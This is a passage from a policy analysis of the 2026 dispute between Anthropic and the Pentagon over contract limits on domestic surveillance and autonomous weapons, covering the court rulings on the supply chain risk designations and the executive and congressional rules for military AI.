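| Have a model aboard a drone choose and kill human targets | Allowed if the attack obeys the law of war | Ruled out because the model runs only in the cloud | Forbidden |
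| Have a model at headquarters assign targets to drones without human approval | The same | Forbidden only where another rule requires human control | Probably forbidden |

OpenAI relies on technical safeguards as well as the contract. It runs the model on cloud servers, keeps control of its safety software, and has engineers with security clearances working with the Pentagon. Anthropic had no such way to check how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, so OpenAI has a good case that its limits are easier to enforce. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself. A drone that has lost its radio link would need one, but a cloud model could still choose the targets before the drones take off.

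The safeguards may also conflict with the White House memorandum of June 2026, which forbids suppliers from making material changes to a system without government approval. OpenAI said in February that it had "full discretion" over its safety software and could update the filters that detect forbidden uses. It is unclear whether the memorandum now overrides that discretion.

### The Pentagon's reply

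Michael replied that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that the Pentagon does not do domestic surveillance. OpenAI reported hearing the same thing in its negotiations. The DIA gave some evidence of restraint in 2021, when it told Wyden's office that it had allowed searches of its American location data only five times in two and a half years.

But "mass surveillance" has no general definition in American law. Michael was right that it is illegal if he meant wiretapping everybody in San Diego, but the term could also cover analysing purchased location records for everybody there. The agencies' own lawyers have said for years that similar purchases need no warrant. Analysts made only five searches, all careful, in two and a half years, partly because each one took so much work, so their record is a poor guide to what agencies will do with AI.

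Officials' good intentions are not a sufficient limit either, because a contract can outlast the officials who sign it. The lawyers who approved the NSA's secret programme after 2001 also believed it was lawful.

The argument that existing law is enough is weaker for autonomous weapons. These weapons are legal, and the Pentagon intends to use them. In September, Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare. His department could argue that existing rules will keep the weapons safe, but Anthropic's limit did more than repeat those rules.

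The Pentagon accepted a written ban on surveillance from OpenAI a day before Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. That weakens Michael's objection to a supplier setting rules that go beyond the statutes. He could fairly answer that OpenAI's clause was easier to accept because it forbids only intentional surveillance, and the Pentagon knows its own intentions better than a supplier does.

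## Who should set the limits

Existing law leaves gaps on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so someone has to decide whether to close them. The Trump administration wants the executive to decide alone. Anthropic wants companies to be free to set limits in their contracts. Others, including some who want the military to adopt AI quickly, think Congress should write the rules. Congress has the best claim, because a statute binds every supplier and every later administration, but it may not act.

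Courts can't write the rules either, but they can stop the government from punishing a supplier unlawfully. Two federal courts reached opposite results on that question in August and September 2026, partly because they were applying different statutes.

### The executive or the supplier

Hegseth stated the executive branch's claim in his post of 27 February, writing that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The executive branch also has practical advantages, since a president can change a rule in a day and his officials know things about an enemy that a company does not. But voters can't punish a president for a use of AI they never hear about, and many of the disputed uses would be classified. If the executive branch alone sets the limits, the same officials write the rule, interpret it and decide whether anyone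 has broken it.

Even Thayer, the Pentagon's main outside supporter in court, accepts judicial review and writes that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so he and Thayer agree that Anthropic could stop supplying it. They disagree about whether Anthropic could attach conditions if it remained a supplier.

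Anthropic bases its claim partly on knowledge of its own product. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of "how these particular models behave", not from second-guessing the department's expertise. That is a good reason to listen to a supplier about reliability, since the engineers who trained a model know its weaknesses better than a general does. It is a much weaker reason to let the supplier decide about surveillance, because even if Claude did it very well, the government would still have to justify doing it at all. On that point Anthropic was mostly acting on what it called its "deeply held values". A company can refuse work on such grounds, but its refusal does not decide national policy.

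A contract also binds only one supplier. Suppose five companies sell equally good models and four of them accept any lawful use. The fifth company's ban on mass surveillance keeps its model out of a surveillance project, but the project goes ahead with another company's model. The ban protects the public only when the Pentagon can't easily replace the supplier, which is also when the ban comes closest to a veto.

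### Fast adoption without a veto or a punishment

Some people who want the armed forces to use much more AI reject both the supplier's veto and the government's punishment of the supplier for it. Three days after Anthropic sued in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, offered a brief supporting the company, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan at the White House, joined the brief, as did Saif Khan, who worked on chip export controls in the Biden administration, and the Institute for Progress, another think tank that wants faster innovation. Michael Sobolik, who argues for a tougher policy towards Beijing, signed a new version in April. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who analysed the Defense Production Act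 threat, filed a separate brief for Anthropic.

Few of these people want to hold the Pentagon back. In their view, the department may insist on its own terms and buy elsewhere if a company refuses them, but it may not use a law against sabotage to punish the refusal. Suppose a company makes the best military radio and won't sell it for use on attack drones. The Pentagon can buy a different radio, pay someone to develop one, or ask Congress for the power to compel the sale. Calling the company a saboteur would not get the Pentagon the radio, though it might frighten away the company's other customers.

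Supporters of this position can also cite the rivalry with China as a reason to oppose the designation. The American lead in AI depends on private companies that choose whether to work for the government, and a small risk of ruin can outweigh the profit from a large contract. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a start-up expects to make $20 million from a Pentagon contract and its other business is worth $2 billion. If it sees a 2% chance that a dispute over terms will destroy the other business, its expected loss is $40 million, twice what it would earn, so it should turn the contract down.

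Trade associations described this kind of fear to both courts. TechNet and three other technology groups filed the *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) in Washington. In a California brief, associations of government contractors reported "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Their members did not know what to do about products they had already built with Claude's help and feared that the government could treat them the same way without findings or process. Matt Schruers, who heads one of the groups in the Washington case, said the Pentagon's actions and the court's April order had created "substantial business uncertainty", according to WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026).

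The evidence of lasting harm is weaker than these statements suggest. The government's lawyers pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. The California judge gave those reports little weight because by then she had blocked most of the measures that frightened customers, and nobody knows how the company would have fared if she had not blocked them.

A more serious objection is that the Pentagon can switch suppliers only if an alternative exists. Claude was hard to replace in February 2026, but the Pentagon completed most of the switch in about six months, and it could probably have done the same by ending its contracts in the ordinary way. If a future supplier is irreplaceable, Congress can decide when the government may compel it to sell.

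### The case for Congress

Rozenshtein has argued that Congress, not the Pentagon or Anthropic, should set the rules for military AI. One advantage of a statute is that it would narrow what the Pentagon's "any lawful use" contract clause allows. Suppose Congress required a court order before any agency used AI to profile more than 1,000 Americans from purchased data. The intelligence unit in the earlier example could then not lawfully profile a million people in Southern California without an order, whether it used Claude, ChatGPT or Grok. AI companies would not have to negotiate a limit, watch for breaches or take calls from commanders.

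Michael's objection to a supplier's veto would not apply to a statute. Members of Congress can also hear secret evidence in closed session and then vote in public, which neither a company nor the Pentagon can do.

Congress acts slowly, and when members cannot agree on a standard, it often tells the Pentagon to write one. Its rules can also become outdated as the technology improves, though Congress could give them an expiry date or write them as performance standards.

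The larger problem is that until Congress acts, an agency can use AI in any way that no statute forbids, as long as it can find a willing supplier. A company's refusal is a poor substitute for a law, but it may be the only limit until then. A company can keep refusing only if the government may not ruin it for doing so, and Anthropic asked the courts to decide whether the government may do that.

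### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic in March 2026. Both let him exclude a supplier over a "supply chain risk", but Congress defined the term differently in each.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
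| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

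Two courts heard the dispute because challenges under the two laws follow different routes. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. Congress created no such route for section 3252, so Anthropic challenged that designation before Rita Lin, a trial judge in California. In the same case, it challenged Trump's ban on federal use of Claude and Hegseth's order to defence contractors. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

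Neither court had much precedent to follow. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment describes the 2018 law as rarely used, and Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the section 3252 designation unprecedented.

### The March injunction and the April order

On 26 March Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. It blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. To get such an order, a company has to show that it will probably win the case and would otherwise suffer harm a court could not repair later. Lin's order returned both sides to their positions on the morning of 27 February. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could still change suppliers by lawful means.

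The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, finding that Anthropic had not met the "stringent requirements" for a stay, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The judges wrote that the "equitable balance here cuts in favor of the government", as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. They meant that, for now, interfering with the Pentagon during a war could do more harm than letting one company lose money. They also agreed to hear the case quickly.

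Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche announced that the court had issued a stay allowing the government to designate Anthropic. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* accused him of distorting the ruling. The criticism was fair, because Anthropic had asked for the stay and the court had refused it. One of the three judges, Karen Henderson, later voted to strike down the designation, so the April order did not reliably show what the judges thought of the law.

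### What counts as a supply chain risk

In her final judgment of 27 August, Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts, not a company's open position on contract terms. She relied on the words "sabotage" and "maliciously", and on a 2010 Senate report about counterfeit parts and malicious code. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic, by contrast, had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow. The government argued that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way, but Lin found no evidence to support that inference. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary whenever it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

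Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law much more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Katsas held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, but it shapes each new version through training. Katsas wrote that the department can't rely on systems that stay "trapped in amber".

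At the hearing in May, both judges worried that a model's behaviour is hard to predict. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description applies to every frontier model.

Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which he considered a narrower law. The rulings are therefore compatible on what the two statutes mean. A company with honest motives could meet the other statute's definition without meeting section 3252's.

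Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and covers only acts that are deliberately subversive and deceptive. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to apply to "honest and upfront enforcement" of a restriction the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk a designation too.

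The law's wording partly supports each side. "Any person" is plainly wider than "an adversary", and a supplier can extract data without deceiving anyone, so not every item on the list involves malice. But "any person" only determines who can create a risk, and the dispute was about what that person has to do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points. He argues that the record of what Congress said about the law points to a different kind of threat, though he accepts that this record is not decisive.

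Henderson's warning about other suppliers is hard to answer. OpenAI, for example, says it controls the safety filters in its Pentagon service. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon might be able to designate OpenAI whenever it disliked how the filters worked. But the 2018 law requires the secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary, so suppliers' protection depends largely on how closely judges examine that finding.

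### Retaliation for speech

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for protected speech, and the two courts disagreed about whether the government had done so. Lin first considered whether Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, and she had unusually direct evidence. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", and Michael had complained in a memorandum that it had chosen to "publicly spat" with the department.

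The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly. Lin found that it had not shown this. Anthropic had kept its two limits for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that claim first appeared after the press began covering the dispute. The government also weakened its case by saying in a court filing that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin concluded that signing the contract would not have spared the company, so the refusal to sign could not fully explain the punishment.

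The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech but found that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion. The majority wrote that the Pentagon had acted on the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term", not on its support for regulating AI.

The judges were partly looking at different things. Lin reviewed Trump's ban, which covered agencies with no part in national defence, and Hegseth's order, which covered contractors' private business. Measures that broad are hard to explain as contract management. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which a contract dispute explains more naturally. It also wrote mainly about Anthropic's support for regulation, whereas Lin gave most weight to the company's public criticism of the Pentagon.

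The government has a better case for excluding Anthropic from the Pentagon's own purchases than Lin allowed. The Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's limits for two years, but that proves little about 2026, because Hegseth made the "any lawful use" clause mandatory that January. The Pentagon would probably have stopped buying from any company that refused the clause, even one that said nothing publicly. But it could have done so without calling Anthropic a possible saboteur, and Anthropic's refusal does not explain why it made that accusation.

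Lin also asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop a company from criticising the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. Lin wrote that earlier cases had already ruled out any argument that doing so would be lawful.

### Deference and notice

Both courts accepted that judges should defer to the executive on national security. They differed over how much explanation the executive must give in return, most clearly about its search for less intrusive measures. Under either statute, the secretary may exclude a supplier only if such measures are not reasonably available.

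Lin looked for evidence that Hegseth had considered alternatives and found only bare statements that none would work. His six identical letters to congressional committees omitted the discussion of alternatives that the law requires. Pentagon regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Lin concluded that even "maximum deference" could not justify the designation.

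Katsas was satisfied with much less. He wrote that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" over the delay and cost of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. He was realistic about the size of that job, since contractors later struggled even to find Claude in their own products. But excluding a supplier completely is nearly always simpler than restricting it, so if simplicity is enough justification, the requirement to consider milder measures will rarely stop a secretary.

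The two courts also weighed testing differently. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude and decides when to install it. She did not consider a risk from versions that did not yet exist to be an emergency. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon could act on that risk in advance. Hegseth's rule that new models must be in service within 30 days of release somewhat supports the majority's view because it leaves testers little time, though that is true of every supplier's models.

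Lin's ruling on notice is in tension with the D.C. Circuit's, even though she relied on a D.C. Circuit case. She held that the government must normally hear from a company before labelling it a security risk, unless there is a real emergency. Nine days before her ruling, the D.C. Circuit had applied that principle to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". In September, the D.C. Circuit held that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic first and hear from it afterwards.

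The majority added that any mistake about notice under the 2018 law had become harmless, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, the company replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his mind. A chance to respond after a decision is worth less than one beforehand. Hegseth had already told the public that "this decision is final", and his refusal came two weeks after the judges heard oral argument. The six-month phase-out also seems inconsistent with the claim of urgency, although the Pentagon could have had good reason to stop new uses of Claude at once while it replaced Claude in existing ones.

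### What the rulings leave undecided

Both rulings stand for now. Civilian agencies such as the State Department may use Claude again, and the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

Anthropic has asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Former security officials, including former CIA director and defense secretary Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI and fits Catholic teaching, as Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports.

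The request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November. Morse predicts that the court will grant it, but bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. A decision to rehear would ordinarily set aside the September judgment, but the exclusion would continue unless the judges suspended it.

The government's appeal in the California case has made even less progress. On 2 April, the government appealed only the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. In August the appeal was still on hold, at both sides' request, pending a ruling by the D.C. Circuit. No Ninth Circuit decision is known, and Lin's final judgment has since superseded the injunction.

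No court has held that a company may dictate how the armed forces use its model, or that the Pentagon must buy from a company whose terms it dislikes. Lin called the department "undisputedly free" to choose its supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's claim, based on the *Youngstown* case, that Trump had no power to order agencies to stop using Claude; the company had mentioned the relevant contracting laws only in passing. She struck down the order for other reasons, including retaliation. A president who gave a security reason and let the company respond first might lawfully issue a similar order.

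The judges did not have to decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise. Even if Anthropic won every remaining appeal, the Pentagon could still profile a million people in Southern California using a model from a supplier that had accepted "all lawful uses".

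## How presidents and Congress have weighed rivalry against limits

Presidents of both parties have cited foreign rivals as a reason to adopt AI in the armed forces faster, but they have disagreed about which uses to forbid. Joe Biden issued a list of banned uses in 2024. Donald Trump withdrew it in June 2026 and relied mostly on existing law. Until that month, Congress had mainly asked the Pentagon for reports and standards. A Senate committee then approved limits on AI in weapons, nuclear launch and domestic surveillance, but they had not become law as of 8 December 2026.

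### The Pentagon's 2020 principles

In February 2020 Mark Esper, a defense secretary in Trump's first administration, adopted five principles for military AI. They required the department to keep people responsible for what AI systems do, reduce unintended bias, make sure staff understand the systems, test each system for its intended uses, and be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of them banned a use outright, so the principles allowed the Pentagon to build an autonomous weapon if it tested the weapon well and kept somebody in charge.

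Esper saw no conflict between the principles and moving quickly on AI. When he announced the principles, he said that the United States and its allies "must accelerate the adoption of AI". A few months earlier, he had warned that Chinese manufacturers were advertising drones that could carry out lethal strikes by themselves.

Congress has since given the principles some legal weight. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a framework for assessing its AI models, which must cover "compliance with ethical principles", among other things, according to Basumallik and colleagues. How much the principles count inside the department has been less clear since Hegseth redefined "Responsible AI" in January 2026.

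### Biden's list of prohibited uses

Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on 24 October 2024, directing the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster. In a speech that day explaining why, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said America could have the best team but "lose because we didn't put it on the field".

A framework issued with the memorandum banned nine uses of AI. Some of the bans, such as the one on "unlawfully" suppressing free speech, only repeated existing law, but others added to it. For example, agencies could not circulate an intelligence report based solely on AI output without warning its readers. For other risky uses, the framework required testing and human oversight, though an agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements if they got in the way of critical operations.

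Biden's bans were looser than the two limits Anthropic later defended. He left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09. His framework stopped analysts from tracking people solely because they had attended a protest, but it did not stop them from searching through everyone's purchased location records to find spies near a naval base.

### What Trump kept and dropped

Trump left Biden's memorandum in place for more than 16 months before rescinding it on 5 June 2026. In the replacement, the White House justified faster adoption of AI by saying that "our competitors" were using it "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The table compares Biden's nine bans with the closest rule in the public text of Trump's memorandum.

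| Use that Biden banned | Closest rule in Trump's memorandum |
|---|---|
| Tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights | A ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" |
| Unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer | A ban on using AI to "censor free speech" |
| Unlawfully disadvantaging people by race, sex, religion and similar traits | A general duty to respect civil liberties |
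| Inferring someone's emotions, with exceptions | None |
| Inferring religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone | None |
| Estimating civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained oversight | A general duty to test AI systems |
| Making the final decision on someone's immigration status | None |
| Circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI without a warning | None |
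| Removing people from steps critical to a president's nuclear decisions | None |

Trump also ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, and these may contain some of the missing rules. Dropping a ban that only restated the law changes little. The rule requiring a warning on intelligence reports was more useful. It was still in force in spring 2026, when a report that an analyst produced with a chatbot nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. It is unclear whether that report carried a warning, but a prominent one might have led an officer to check the cargo before the aircraft took off.

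Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon under Biden, sees "more continuity than change" between the two memorandums. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Vinh Nguyen, he approves of Trump's emphasis on commanders' responsibility but doubts that everyone in the administration feels bound by rules Congress sets. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks Congress should write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into statute, because the executive should not decide alone what counts as unlawful.

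The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, is more critical. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses Trump of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. As the table shows, Horowitz is right about responsibility and testing, which appear in both memorandums, but most of the specific bans are gone, as EPIC says.

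### Early access to new models

On 2 June, three days before the memorandum, Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order set up a voluntary framework for assessing what frontier models can do in cyber operations, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Companies can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

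Early access could make fast adoption safer. It would double the time for testing when added to the 30 days that Hegseth allows after a public release. But a test of hacking ability shows little about how often a model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The order also doesn't limit what the Pentagon may do with a model afterwards.

The government soon went beyond voluntary cooperation. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

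Observers disagree about whether Trump had become more cautious. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the order and the memorandum together as a turn away from the freedom Trump first gave AI companies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compares the memorandum with Biden's and describes a shift towards speed. Both comparisons are right, because Trump was supervising AI companies more closely while giving his own agencies more freedom to use their models.

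### Chip export controls

Export controls can help the United States stay ahead of China without loosening any limit on its own use of AI. In October 2022 Biden restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A few weeks earlier his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

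In the earlier example, the Pentagon takes ten months to install a new model and the PLA takes two, so American forces end up two months behind despite a six-month lead in models. If chip controls lengthened China's lag from six months to twelve, the Pentagon would be four months ahead without changing its reviews. Cutting its approval time from ten months to four would gain the same six months but leave less time to find errors.

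The example is favourable to chip controls because it leaves out smuggling and distillation, which weaken them. The controls also reduce American chipmakers' sales and give Chinese buyers a reason to invest in Huawei's chips.

Trump has not followed a consistent policy on chips. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argued that such sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That commercial argument is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the claim that the race is too close for the Pentagon to accept limits on its own use of AI. In November 2026 the administration tightened its controls and began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the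 law firm Morrison Foerster.

Congress has been divided too. The proposed GAIN AI Act would have required American chipmakers to serve US companies before selling abroad, but negotiators left it out of the fiscal 2026 defence act, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. They did include limits on American investment in advanced Chinese technology. Senator Elizabeth Warren supported the measure, saying it would help develop the most sensitive technology "here in America", but she opposed Hegseth's threat to use emergency powers under the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

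### Reports and notices before 2026

Congress often cites China in its defence bills. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee justified its recommendation by citing the threat from "increasingly aligned adversaries, including the People’s Republic of China". On autonomous weapons, however, Congress had mostly asked the Pentagon to explain its decisions.

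Basumallik and colleagues trace the reporting requirements through three annual defence acts. In the fiscal 2024 act, Congress told the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. A year later, it required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. In the fiscal 2026 act, it required written notice within 30 days whenever the Pentagon waives the directive. Each notice must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and how long the Pentagon expects it to last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

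These rules let Congress object to a waiver but do not prevent one. The Pentagon also does not have to send a new notice if a waiver runs past its expected end. A waiver for the first month of a war could therefore continue for a year without another notice, although the annual report might mention it.

The fiscal 2026 act also bans the department from using certain foreign AI products, including DeepSeek. It creates a senior committee to plan for much more advanced AI and study what adversaries are doing with it. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee and suggested that it look closely at competition with China. The committee's report is due by the end of January 2027.

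Congress allowed much more time for safety assessments, giving the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish its framework for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, the Pentagon could install and replace several generations of models before then. The deadlines may be realistic for such a large department, but they do little to limit what it installs in the meantime.

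### Five Senate bills

Five Democratic proposals on military AI reached the Senate in the weeks around the June 2026 debate on the defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York proposed on 2 June to ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons. Two days later Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which he had developed with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Small Wars Journal reported that the bill would write the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 into law.

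Senator Adam Schiff of California focused on accountability in the *HALO Act*, which would give the Pentagon 90 days to write clear chain-of-command rules for weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". The bill would therefore cover some software that proposes targets for an officer to approve. This matters because most current uses of frontier models fall outside Directive 3000.09. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, a former CIA analyst, introduced a separate proposal.

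The most influential proposal was the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, introduced on 8 June by Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island. Coons is the senior Democrat on defence spending, and Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. The committee's Republican majority accepted language that largely follows their bill, along with substantial parts of Kelly's. Support in Congress for some limits on military AI therefore extended beyond the Democrats.

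The text the committee finished on 10 June would require the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, but also to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop each system, and each would need a fail-safe that returns control to a person. Each system would also have to record the data and logic it used to select targets, so that investigators could later work out why, for example, a drone had attacked a bus.

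The committee also wanted a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If it covered intelligence software as well as weapons, the near-boarding of the Chinese ship would belong in it, and other commands could learn that a chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo before their own analysts made the same mistake. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to test systems under realistic conditions, though the administration had proposed cutting its budget by two thirds.

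The committee's text would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon. Democrats and a Republican had proposed a similar ban in 2023. That ban would have constrained the armed forces very little, because the Pentagon already intended to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. The committee left out Gillibrand's proposal on targeting, which was harder to accept because planners may want AI to help locate mobile missile launchers.

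### How much judgment the Coons-Reed bill requires

The Coons-Reed bill takes much of its language from the 2020 principles. Four of the five appear in similar words, but the bill replaces the duty to minimise unintended bias with a duty to "ensure accuracy". A system can be accurate overall and still be biased. For example, a face recognition system that is right for 99% of one group of 900 people and 89% of another group of 100 is 98% accurate overall, but its error rate is eleven times as high for the smaller group. The change may have made the bill easier for Republicans to support.

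The bill also tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Directive 3000.09 leaves undefined. Level 1 covers weapons that would pose little or no risk to life if they failed, and Level 2 covers those that would pose a moderate or high risk. But the bill does not specify what a person must do at either level. A drone that hunts tanks would be at Level 2, and its operators still would not know whether an officer must approve each attack.

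The directive now requires three officials for each of its two senior reviews. Coons and Reed's bill would give both reviews to the under secretary for research and engineering, who would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before the second. The current under secretary, Emil Michael, wants the Pentagon to use software "in an unconstrained way". The bill would give him more control over the decision, but he would have to apply standards that Congress had set.

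Each approval would last three years and would also cover any "substantially similar variant". Companies release new models several times a year. If the Pentagon treated the latest version of ChatGPT as a variant of the previous one, a model with new faults could be used in a weapon without its own review. The bill does require monitoring after fielding, which might find some of those faults.

Coons and Reed would exempt a weapon that no operator continuously watches if the secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, told the defence committees, and received no objection from any of them within 30 days. A committee's objection might have no legal force, since the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overrule the executive in this way without passing a law. Agencies often respect such objections anyway because the committees influence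 their budgets.

Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate committee's text does not directly address the directive's existing waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. They also suggest that if Congress chooses detailed rules, those rules should expire after one or two years. Members would then have to reconsider rules that had hindered troops or that new technology had made outdated.

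### Surveillance of people in the United States

The Senate committee's draft would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association found the committee's protections less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals, although the ban sounds stricter than Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance. The committee relied on the Coons-Reed bill, whose wording shows how much could depend on an exception.

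Coons and Reed would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to track or profile people in the United States without a warrant based on probable cause of a crime. The rule would apply "regardless of the origin of the data used", which seems to include purchased data. They would exempt "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law".

An intelligence unit that wants to profile a million people in Southern California from purchased records would, on a narrow reading of the exception, need a statute that authorises the project, and there probably isn't one. On a broad reading, any project that no law forbids is "in accordance with" the law. Government lawyers already argue that agencies may buy such records without a warrant, so on that reading they could approve the project, and the ban would achieve almost nothing.

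Coons and Reed needed some exception. A court order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which is different from probable cause of a crime. Without an exception, the Pentagon could not use a model to translate the calls of a Chinese spy whom a court had allowed it to wiretap. Coons and Reed could have written a narrower exception that named the foreign intelligence laws and required a court order for bulk analysis of purchased data. That would have protected ordinary counterintelligence and closed the gap that worried Anthropic.

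### The House version and the October bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own defence bill on 4 June, as Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports. The bill would give the Pentagon a year to revise its policy on autonomous weapons, compared with the 90 days Trump had allowed. The new policy would have to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end an attack. The bill would therefore leave most of the detailed rules to the Pentagon, while the Senate committee wanted to write them into law.

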